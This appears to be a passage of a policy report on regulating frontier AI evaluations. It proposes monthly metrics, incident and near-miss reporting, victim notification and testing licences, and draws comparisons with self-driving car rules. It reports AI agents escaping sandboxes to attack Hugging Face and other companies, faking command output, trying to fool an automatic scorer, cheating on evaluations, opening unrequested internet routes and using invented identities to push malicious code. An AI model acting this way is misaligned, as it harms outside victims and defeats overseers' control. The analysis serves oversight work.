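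What OpenAI reported for June would have depended on how a crossing was defined. By the end of the month, staff knew about the agents' message board but not about their break-in to the software service, so OpenAI could have reported no crossings if only break-ins counted. The definition above includes misuse of a permitted service, so the message board would have counted, and a regulator would have had a reason to ask why the evaluation was still running. Even so, a monthly report filed in mid-July would have arrived too late to protect Hugging Face, so serious incidents need a separate, much faster report.

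Total runs are a poor denominator on their own because some tests are riskier than others. AISI's record was about 1,900 times worse per run than Anthropic's, but its score reflects a riskier test, much as Company A's score reflects harder streets.

A developer could also improve its rate by adding thousands of runs on sealed mathematics problems, the equivalent of Smith's easy freeway miles. Runs also differ in length. One might last a minute and another several days, and OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Hours of agent activity are harder to manipulate than runs, particularly if the developer reports connected hacking tests separately from sealed ones.

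### A monthly report for evaluations

These results suggest a somewhat different list from the one a regulator might have started with.

| Figure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Agent-hours and runs | By type of evaluation, and by whether agents had any connection beyond the sandbox |
| Unmonitored share | Agent-hours without a working monitor, including evaluations that never had one |
| Staged attacks | How many an outsider inserted, how many the monitor caught, and how long each run continued |
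| Boundary crossings | Incidents, runs and affected organisations, with the dates of each crossing and its discovery |
| Stopped runs | The number and the reasons, with no target and no penalty |

Counting incidents, runs and organisations separately prevents a misleading total. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was one incident, while Anthropic's first six runs affected three organisations. The dates an incident happened and was discovered also show how long the developer took to notice it, and a developer that searches its records promptly will have a shorter delay.

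Stopped runs still belong in the report because a sudden change in their number can reveal a problem, such as a faulty task or a new model that behaves worse. The regulator should use them to decide what to ask, not to rank developers. California set a useful precedent by letting the DMV request up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a system failure. The equivalent for an evaluation would be the complete transcript, which the developer would have to keep.

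Most of this would take little work, because developers' computers already record when agents start and stop. The staged attacks would take much more, because an outsider would have to design them and change them often to keep developers from training their monitors to recognise the test. Even then, monitors that scored well might miss an attack that nobody had thought to stage.

Not all of the report needs to be public. SFMTA worried that California was moving away from publishing data that independent researchers could use, and the DMV had not released several of the new reporting templates for comment. Companies may also redact what they consider confidential. An AI regulator could reasonably withhold a description of the attacks that a monitor misses, since it would help attackers evade the monitor. The number of agent-hours and the share that nobody was monitoring would help an attacker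 much less, so the regulator could publish both every month.

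## Reporting incidents during testing

A monthly report is too slow for an emergency, so regulators of self-driving cars also require companies to report individual crashes. This kind of reporting rule has six parts: the event that triggers it, the deadline, the recipient, the content, the rules on publication, and the penalty for a missing or false report. SB 53 has all six, but a California official said the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

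### Crash reports for self-driving cars

California originally required companies testing self-driving cars to report to the DMV, within ten days, any collision on a public road that damaged property or hurt someone. Companies with deployment permits had no such duty, although the California State Assembly notes that they sent the DMV crash data anyway. Since April 2026, the duty has covered both testing and deployment. Companies report in the federal format, and must keep using it for California even if the federal government abolishes its own reporting requirement.

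NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal requirement issued in June 2021, applies to a crash if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company must therefore still report a crash if the system switched itself off just before impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives information about an actual or alleged crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, so the company cannot postpone its report by delaying its own investigation.

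NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report, and a crash that only damages property now has to be included only if the company expects the damage to exceed $1,000. A crash involving a driver-assistance system no longer has to be reported just because a car was towed away. Five days is reasonable when a crash is over and the company needs time to get the facts right, but it is a long time if the same fault could injure someone else the next day.

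In the 12 months before June 2026, companies reported 927 crashes of self-driving vehicles to NHTSA, according to the Assembly. Since 2021, they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, including 183 with minor injuries and seven with serious ones. These figures show that most reported crashes are minor, and they can reveal patterns worth investigating, such as repeated rear-end collisions. They do not show who was at fault or how many crashes occurred per mile. The $1,000 threshold also makes it harder to compare recent years with earlier ones.

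Some companies know about more of their crashes than others. A robotaxi company has cameras and sensors on every car and records even the slightest bump, whereas a carmaker may not hear about a crash in a customer's car unless the owner complains. The company that monitors its cars more closely will report more crashes, even if its cars are no less safe.

### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

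Cruise could plausibly blame bad luck for what happened before the car first stopped, but the dragging that followed was a failure of its own software. Regulators needed to know about the dragging before letting Cruise's other cars continue driving.

Cruise staff met officials from several agencies the next day and played a video. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop, that it learned about the dragging from another government agency, and that it did not receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording.

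Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate Cruise's response, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on the video to show officials what happened. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the DMV meeting. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. The poor connection cannot explain why Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

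The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never regained them. The financial penalties came much later:

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 for withholding information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
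| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000, in an agreement in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation |

These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the billions General Motors had spent on the company. Losing the permits mattered far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024. A regulator without the power to stop a company from operating would have much less leverage over it.

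The DMV relied on Cruise to choose what to show and describe, which was a problem whether Cruise's staff were dishonest or careless. If Cruise had been required to send the complete recording with its first report, the DMV could have compared the two and caught a misleading summary much more easily.

California has since strengthened the DMV's powers, and the DMV can now act against a company that does not answer a preliminary request for information. A police officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer judged the car dangerous. The DMV can then ask for video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. Someone outside the company starts this process, so it does not depend on the company deciding that it has something to report.

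### Pony.ai's rounding error

Pony.ai's crash in October 2021 shows what investigators can learn from a good record. One of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign, and the company reported the crash. NHTSA found that the self-driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before impact. It shut down because tiny rounding differences had caused a diagnostic check to falsely detect a mismatch in the car's location data.

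Nobody could have identified the fault in the code from a short description of a car hitting a sign. The crash also shows why the federal order covers systems that were on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, since Pony.ai's system was technically off when the car hit the sign. The company corrected the code and recalled only three vehicles.

Pony.ai had less to lose by being open than Cruise did, because its car had not injured anyone. It reported promptly, but the DMV still took away its driverless permit soon afterward, and later acted against the company again over violations on its safety drivers' records. If regulators treat every honest report as grounds for suspension, other companies will have a reason to interpret the reporting trigger narrowly. The DMV can now impose lesser restrictions, which should reduce that incentive.

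### What frontier developers must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same four triggers, while the EU uses a different list. In the table, the EU deadlines given in days come from the voluntary Code of Practice, and the other EU rules come from the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A "serious incident" |
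| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
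| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Reportable incidents under SB 53, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces its definitions, include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in "death or bodily injury", and loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". Each of these requires at least one person to be injured or killed, so data theft alone does not qualify.

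A third trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The remaining trigger, which does not require harm, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

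SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, and only if the tester designed the evaluation to produce that deception. If a developer lost control of a model during an evaluation and the model injured someone, the developer would still have to report the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

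The EU's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under the Code, a company that learns its model was involved has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. A list that includes cyberattacks fits what happened in 2026 much better than one centred on bodily injury.

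### Did the 2026 incidents meet a trigger?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

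Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the three triggers that require harm. It is less clearly right for deception, because the outside investigators found that agents had faked command output and tried to fool the automatic scorer, which is arguably one of a developer's controls. However, the investigators thought the agents seldom meant to deceive people.

OpenAI's best defence, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, is that an attack with little financial damage and no physical injury did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. Hundreds of agents had just done both on a smaller scale. A regulator could reasonably have asked for a report, though a company could in good faith have declined to file one.

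Anthropic's incidents are further from meeting the reporting trigger. Its models broke into real companies, but Anthropic did not find that they had deceived Anthropic to get around its monitoring. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. That does not count either, because the trigger covers only deception of the developer.

SB 53's reporting duty applies to frontier developers, so AISI and Irregular would not have had to report even a qualifying incident. Anthropic might have had to, since a developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its models, wherever it happens. That wording helps only if the outside tester tells the developer what happened. A better rule would also require whoever runs the test to report directly.

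New York's law could not have applied because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU AI Act's reporting triggers fit the attack on Hugging Face better, if the Act covered the tests at all. OpenAI's agents copied private data, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so there is a good case that the attack counts as a serious incident.

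OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office. It also told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. It is harder to find out whether any company sent California a report, because the state keeps such reports confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

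### A deadline that starts with discovery

If all of these incidents had been reportable under SB 53, developers would have had 15 days from "discovering" each one to report it, according to the reporting provisions on Counsel Stack.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First breach of an outsider | 11 July | April |
| Developer discovers it | 19–20 July | 24 July |
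| Time undetected | About 8 days | About 3 months |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |
| SB 53 deadline | 3–4 August | 8 August |

Both companies went public well before the deadline, but Anthropic took about ten times as long as OpenAI to find its first break-in. The incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went undiscovered for about seven months, and Anthropic could then have waited another 15 days to report it without breaking the rule. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that doesn't read its records never has to report.

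The shorter deadlines elsewhere have the same weakness. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July for OpenAI and 27 July for Anthropic, and the EU Code's five-day deadline on 25 and 29 July. Both companies could have met either deadline with a brief private notice, and neither deadline would have shortened the months before Anthropic found out what had happened.

California's original crash rule avoided this by counting the deadline from the collision. That works because a company will almost certainly notice when a test car with a driver in it crashes. An AI developer may not notice a break-in, so a deadline counted from the event would sometimes be impossible to meet. The law could instead count from when a competent developer should have known about the break-in, and require developers to search their records regularly.

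Once Anthropic looked, it found its first three incidents in about a day. If it had done a similar search every month, it would probably have found the April break-in by the end of May. The search missed the January incident, so the duty to search would need to be updated as the tools improve. Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 25* that Zack Korman, who runs a company that oversees AI agents, told TIME it was "irresponsible" not to monitor a cybersecurity evaluation. Saunders also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the many evaluations the company ran at once. A regulator should not accept that as a reason for late discovery, because the developer decides how many evaluations to run.

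It is also unclear what a company has to discover before it must report. OpenAI's staff saw three warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that it had discovered only odd behaviour on its own network. The table shows when reports would have been due if each of these events had triggered one.

| What OpenAI's staff noticed | Date | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
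|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misusing the software service | About 26 May | About 29 May | About 10 June |
| Agents using it as a message board | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents had broken into the service | 4–7 July | 7–10 July | 19–22 July |

Agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A 72-hour deadline would have required all three reports before then, but under a 15-day deadline the June report would have been due a day too late. The length of the deadline matters much more when a report concerns a warning sign than when the harm is already done. Even an early report would have helped only if the regulator had staff who understood it and could make OpenAI pause the evaluation.

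### Near misses

Those three warning signs were near misses, events that could have harmed outsiders but had not yet. SB 53 would require a developer to report a near miss only if it met the deception trigger. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had paused another unreleased model after it escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website where developers share code. KQED points out that the government cannot tell how often this happens at companies that choose not to disclose it.

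Testers sometimes ask a model to escape. In April, a researcher asked an early Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and report back, according to KQED. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet, which nobody had asked for. Developers should not have to report a model for doing as it was asked, but an exception for evaluations should cover only the behaviour that the tester requested, within the boundaries the tester set.

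A near-miss rule also needs a trigger narrow enough to keep the number of reports manageable. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so requiring developers to report every attempt to cheat would produce a very large number of reports that offer little insight. A more manageable rule would require a report only when an agent gets past a barrier that the tester intended to keep closed. If the agent could then reach outsiders, the developer should send a short notice within 72 hours. Other cases could go into a monthly report, much as the federal crash order separates serious crashes from minor ones.

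Arnold and Llerena favour a similar division, with a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. They think deadlines could be looser for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can concentrate on fixing the problem. Looser deadlines make sense for the full report, but the notice could be a few sentences long, and OpenAI's experience in June is a strong reason to send it promptly.

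Companies will report near misses more readily if they do not risk punishment for doing so. In American aviation, NASA has long collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to fine a developer for a near miss that it found and reported promptly, while keeping penalties for concealment and for ignoring repeated warnings.

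### What a report should contain

SB 53 requires very little information. The state's form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. Cruise could have met similar requirements with an accurate date and a plain statement that its car had hit a pedestrian and stopped.

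Arnold and Llerena list what a government would need to know to understand the Hugging Face attack, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, whether there had been earlier warning signs, and how long the company took to respond. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because nobody can anticipate every useful question. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further and proposes that, for the most extreme threats, a government agency should have extensive access to the model and the relevant documents, and the power to make all relevant developers improve their security in response.

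For an evaluation, the raw record is the full transcript of each run, the network logs and the instructions. Outsiders have seen some of this, but on the companies' terms. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Cruise's video was allegedly incomplete too, because it ended early. The comparison is only partly fair, because OpenAI later published its own account of what happened in May. But investigators cannot check that account without access to the records from that month.

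A regulator should be able to require a developer to preserve the whole record from the first warning sign, and should be able to read any part of it. Independent experts could do much of the reading. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) notes that Governor Newsom had just signed legislation to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks, and to regulate AI auditors. These reviewers would be much more useful after an incident if the developer could not choose which days of the record they could examine.

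### Confidentiality

California exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies may redact what they consider trade secrets even from those copies. From 2027, the public will get a yearly summary of anonymised and combined information. Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's confidential portal.

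There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A description of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack before others have fixed the same weakness, and victims may not want their names published. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, but promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package.

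None of this justifies waiting a year and then publishing only an anonymous total. So few companies build frontier models that an anonymised summary will either contain almost no information or let readers work out which company is involved. Other developers also need the information much sooner. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had gone public, and might not have done so if OpenAI had only filed a confidential report in July.

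Publicity also led OpenAI to publish a fuller account. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure from within the industry, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for details of the attack that others could study. OpenAI published its technical report about a month later. A regulator could make such publicity routine by publishing the developer's name, the dates of the incident and its discovery, and the type of failure within a few weeks. It would withhold the technical route until the developer had closed it.

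### Telling the victims

None of the three sets of rules in the table requires a developer to warn an organisation attacked by its model. The 24-hour duty in SB 53 comes closest, but it applies only to an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and it requires the developer to warn an authority rather than the organisation.

The victim usually needs the information more urgently than the regulator, because it may have to change stolen passwords, remove planted programs and tell its customers. California law already requires companies to disclose many data breaches, but they can only disclose the ones they know about. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. Without that notice, the two it reached might never have known they had anything to fix.

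OpenAI proposed to California that developers give victims "prompt" notice. This should mean within 24 hours of a credible suspicion, even if the developer cannot yet explain what happened. The first message needs only the time of the attack, the systems and credentials involved, and someone to call, and further details can follow as the investigation continues.

Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its findings on 30 July. A small company might also ignore an email from a stranger claiming that an AI model had broken into its database. Developers should therefore copy each notice to a national cybersecurity agency, which has more practice at finding the right person to tell.

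## Whether frontier evaluations should need permission

Incident reports and notices to victims come after an agent has reached someone else's systems. A permission rule would let somebody outside the company object before the first run. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Some evaluations can seriously harm outsiders.
2. Developers left to themselves do not contain those evaluations well enough.
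3. A regulator can judge a test plan in advance.
4. The benefit of doing so exceeds the cost of delay.

The argument needs all four, so a critic can accept that the summer's incidents were serious and still oppose licensing.

### Permission to release and permission to test

Most American proposals would require permission to release a model but not to test it. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 to make independent safety tests mandatory for the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous deployments. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a mandatory review before public release. The Future of Life Institute's December proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, would go further by requiring independent testing before a system is "used or deployed", which could cover a company's internal use.

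The federal government has so far avoided requiring even a licence to release a model. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had compared their planned framework to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June instead invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that part of the order does not authorise mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order to create a licence, but Congress still could.

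After the Hugging Face attack, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to Washington to ask for an investigation and for rules on transparency about testing. In Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, a larger coalition asked Congress to examine whether testing needs stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. Neither group asked for a testing licence, although a licence is one way Congress could answer that question.

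### Whether evaluations can seriously harm outsiders

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack the first known case in which an AI system identified a target on its own, against its developer's intentions. Critics can reply that the damage was limited. Public Citizen's coalition accepts that the incidents it lists ended before they did more significant harm. Anthropic reports that its models got into companies using basic methods that criminals also use, such as exploiting weak passwords. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and would normally rely on existing laws for particular industries.

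The limited damage is only partly reassuring, because it depended on which systems the agents happened to reach and, as AISI acknowledged of its own incident, on people's vigilance. The agents' use of basic methods is not very reassuring either, because if an agent can break into a company through a weak password, a model does not need exceptional skill to hurt someone.

This premise is true of a fairly small class of tests, in which a capable agent is told to attack something and has some possible way to reach systems outside the test. An evaluation that asks a model chemistry questions may produce alarming answers, but it gives the model no way to break into anyone's database. A permission rule covering every evaluation would be hard to defend on these grounds.

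### Whether developers contain their tests

In a letter published by Representative Casar's office, lawmakers stressed that OpenAI's model had roamed the internet undetected for days and that Anthropic had missed its own models' attacks for months. Dillingham's explanation, in *Control Failure*, is that the companies believe they are in a race and so see money spent on controlling models as money taken from improving them.

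The companies can reasonably answer that their mistakes have already caused them serious setbacks. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, moved staff to security and safety work, and said in late August that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It described the cost and delay to its research as significant. That experience gives a company strong reasons to prevent another escape, whatever the law requires.

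Lorica reports that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. This response was much better than the one in June, and no outside victim is known. But OpenAI had every incentive to seal its systems, and it still left a gap in them two months after its most embarrassing incident.

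The companies' incentives are also incomplete, because some of the harm falls on others. OpenAI bears the consequences of its own delays, but Hugging Face had to repair its own servers. Other developers lost nothing, so they may not have learned the lesson. The premise was clearly true in July and is probably less true of OpenAI and Anthropic now. There is too little public information to judge most of their competitors.

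### Whether a regulator can judge a test plan

Lorica doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems. Critics of licensing can point to AISI, which has the expertise that most regulators lack, but whose agents still acted against outsiders from 25 to 28 July. A reviewer would probably have approved OpenAI's plan. The company says it had "tested and validated" its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

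These objections are serious if the regulator tries to predict what a model will do, but weaker if it asks a few checkable questions, such as who is watching the runs and whether anyone has tested the environment's isolation by trying to connect to the internet from inside it. The answers can reveal a missing safeguard even when the regulator can't predict how the model will behave.

AISI's case also supports outside review more than it first appears to. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a reviewer outside the team could have asked why this test was an exception. The team might still have convinced the reviewer, since open internet access was common practice in the field and a reviewer from the same field could have shared the team's assumption. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time, which is roughly what a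 licensing authority would have asked of them.

The body that grants permission for evaluations should not approve its own. AISI could advise a licensing authority, but someone other than AISI would have to approve its tests.

Private reviewers could supply some of the missing expertise. Lorica compares two precedents. Credit rating agencies took payment from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top grades to many bad securities before the financial crisis. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products such as electrical equipment, works from independent standards and has long experience of how products fail. Lorica prefers the second precedent, and notes that Anthropic has begun giving METR's researchers access similar to an employee's. A reviewer with that access could check the sandbox itself instead of a description of it.

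### Whether the benefit exceeds the cost of delay

Evaluations are meant to find dangers before customers encounter them, so a rule that slows them down could make the public less safe. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the price of computing already constrain the people who evaluate frontier models. If a developer has fixed its release date, each week spent waiting for a permit leaves one less week for testing.

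How much a permission requirement would burden testing depends on what needs approval. Anthropic's search covered 141,006 runs. If an official spent half an hour on each, reviewing them would take about 70,500 hours, or a year's work for 35 people, which would make a useful testing programme unworkable. Approving whole evaluations is more manageable but can still be slow. If a developer submitted ten evaluations one after another and each waited 30 days for approval, the waits would total about ten months. Submitting all ten together would reduce the wait to 30 days.

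Developers might also avoid the tests that need permission. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about reporting. If a duty to report applies only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company has a reason to assess less or to do it badly. A licence for hacking evaluations alone would have the same effect, since a developer could avoid it by not testing whether its model can hack. The remedy is to require certain tests before release and before wide internal use, so that a developer that avoids the licence can't release the model or use it widely within the company.

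The rest of the disagreement is about how much harm the average break-in does. Suppose, for illustration, that licensing costs developers and the regulator a total of $60 million a year and prevents three break-ins a year. It pays for itself if the average break-in would have done $20 million of harm. Nobody has published a total for the 2026 incidents, but most of them probably did far less harm than that. If one break-in in 100 did $2 billion of damage, however, the average would be $20 million even if the other 99 did none.

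People who consider such a disaster very unlikely, as Lorica seems to, can therefore reasonably conclude from these incidents that licensing is not worth the money, while those who read them as a warning of worse to come will conclude the opposite. The numbers from 2026 are not enough to show who is right, which is a good reason to choose a form of permission that is inexpensive if the pessimists are wrong.

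### Large companies and small testers

OpenAI's request for stricter Californian rules prompted suspicion about its motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as warning that the cost of monitoring and safety staff could become a "moat" that protects established companies. OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary even if they favor established companies.

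The usual way to protect small companies is to exempt them. Lehane, writing for OpenAI, wants federal safety requirements to apply only to the "handful" of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. SB 53 sets its threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue. These limits would protect most start-ups, which do not build frontier models anyway.

Revenue thresholds would work badly for a testing licence, because some of the riskiest tests take place at small organisations. The faulty environments in Anthropic's incidents came from Irregular, a contractor. A threshold would exempt a firm like that, along with most nonprofit evaluators and university groups. The licence requirement should therefore depend on how dangerous the test is rather than on the tester's size.

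A permit requirement would burden small evaluators, and losing them would weaken testing. Anthropic values outside partners partly because they build more varied test environments than it could build alone. A regulator could reduce the burden by licensing a few shared facilities where small groups can run dangerous tests under the facility's permit. A university group could then book time at a facility instead of setting up its own security department.

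### Uber's move to Arizona

Critics of test permits often cite California's enforcement of its own permit rule. In December 2016, Uber began running self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a test permit. It argued that it did not need one, because a person in the driver's seat had to monitor the car. After a week of argument, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Somerville and Sage (2016) reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* that the next day Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit.

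Arizona had been competing for the business. Governor Doug Ducey promoted the state on social media as an alternative during the dispute (Galvan, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*, 2016). He accused California of slowing innovation with "more bureaucracy and more regulation" (Auto Rental News, *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco*, 2016). Uber had also announced a research partnership with the University of Arizona the year before (Kokalitcheva, 2016).

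The episode shows that a permit rule can drive tests away, but it is weaker evidence that the rule was too strict. The permit cost $150, and 20 other companies had one. The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016) quotes the DMV's offer to help Uber get a permit "as expeditiously as possible". Uber objected more to the principle than to the paperwork, and it got a California permit in March 2017.

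Arizona also accepted the risk that California had refused. Fifteen months after the trucks arrived, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Requiring a permit, as California did, might not have prevented her death, but Arizona had given up its chance to ask how Uber kept its drivers alert.

Evaluations are much easier to move than cars because a developer can rent computers in another country without sending anyone there. Moving an evaluation also doesn't remove the risk. When Uber's cars left San Francisco, they no longer endangered pedestrians there, but an agent running in another country can still attack a company in California. A state that drives evaluations abroad could therefore lose oversight of them while still facing most of the danger.

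A licensing rule should therefore depend on where a model is offered rather than where it is tested. A government could require any company offering a frontier model in its market to show that its high-risk tests met the licence conditions, wherever they took place. California already counts some truck miles driven in other states on similar terms. Such a rule would not reach a developer that never sells in that market, but few leading developers would willingly give up the American or European market.

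In a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), some senators warned that unpredictable government control over American models could push users towards Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the administration suspended two Anthropic models on 12 June. A share price is poor evidence of where users went, and the suspension applied to models already in use rather than to testing. The warning about unpredictability still applies to a testing licence. Third Way, which supports mandatory review, also says that a system without predictable and equal treatment will fail. Published criteria and a deadline for each decision would address much of this concern.

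### Forms of permission

Permission can mean anything from a signature on every test to an insurance certificate.

| Form | What happens before a test | Wait for each new test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each test | A regulator reads the plan and must agree | Until the regulator decides | Tests queue, and hurried reviewers approve them without much thought |
| Licence for a facility or programme | A regulator approves the environments, staff and procedures once, then inspects them | None, within the licence's limits | A new kind of test may differ from what the regulator considered |
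| Notice and a waiting period | The tester files a plan, and the regulator can object | A fixed period, such as 30 days | An overworked regulator may let a bad plan through by staying silent |
| Registration only | The tester tells the regulator that the test will happen | None | Nobody has to judge the plan |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | An insurer decides whether to cover the tester, and at what price | Until the tester has cover | Insurers have little data, and victims may never learn that they have a claim |

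American drug trials are the best-known example of notice with a waiting period. A company that wants to give a new drug to people must first send the FDA its trial plan, its animal test results and details of how it makes the drug, then wait 30 days. If the FDA does not object, the trial can start. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold" before or after the trial begins if it thinks the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk. An ethics committee called an institutional review board must also approve the plan.

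These rules owe much to a disaster during testing. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, was not approved for sale in the United States, but its prospective seller had supplied it to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients. The requirement for approval before sale had kept the drug off the market, as intended, but had not protected the patients who took it during testing. In 1962, Congress gave the FDA much stronger control over trials.

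The most useful detail for AI is that a company has to wait the 30 days only once, before its first trial of a drug. It can begin a later trial of the same drug as soon as a review board, which is closer to the work than the FDA, has approved the new plan and the company has filed it with the FDA.

A 30-day wait would be reasonable for a year-long programme but disproportionate for a single evaluation. AISI's agents took all their unsanctioned actions within four days, and a whole evaluation may take less time than filling in the form. Drug trials also differ from hacking evaluations in who bears the risk. Trial volunteers know about the drug and have agreed to take it, while outsiders who could be harmed by an evaluation have not agreed to the risk. This favours requiring a decision from the regulator instead of treating its silence as consent.

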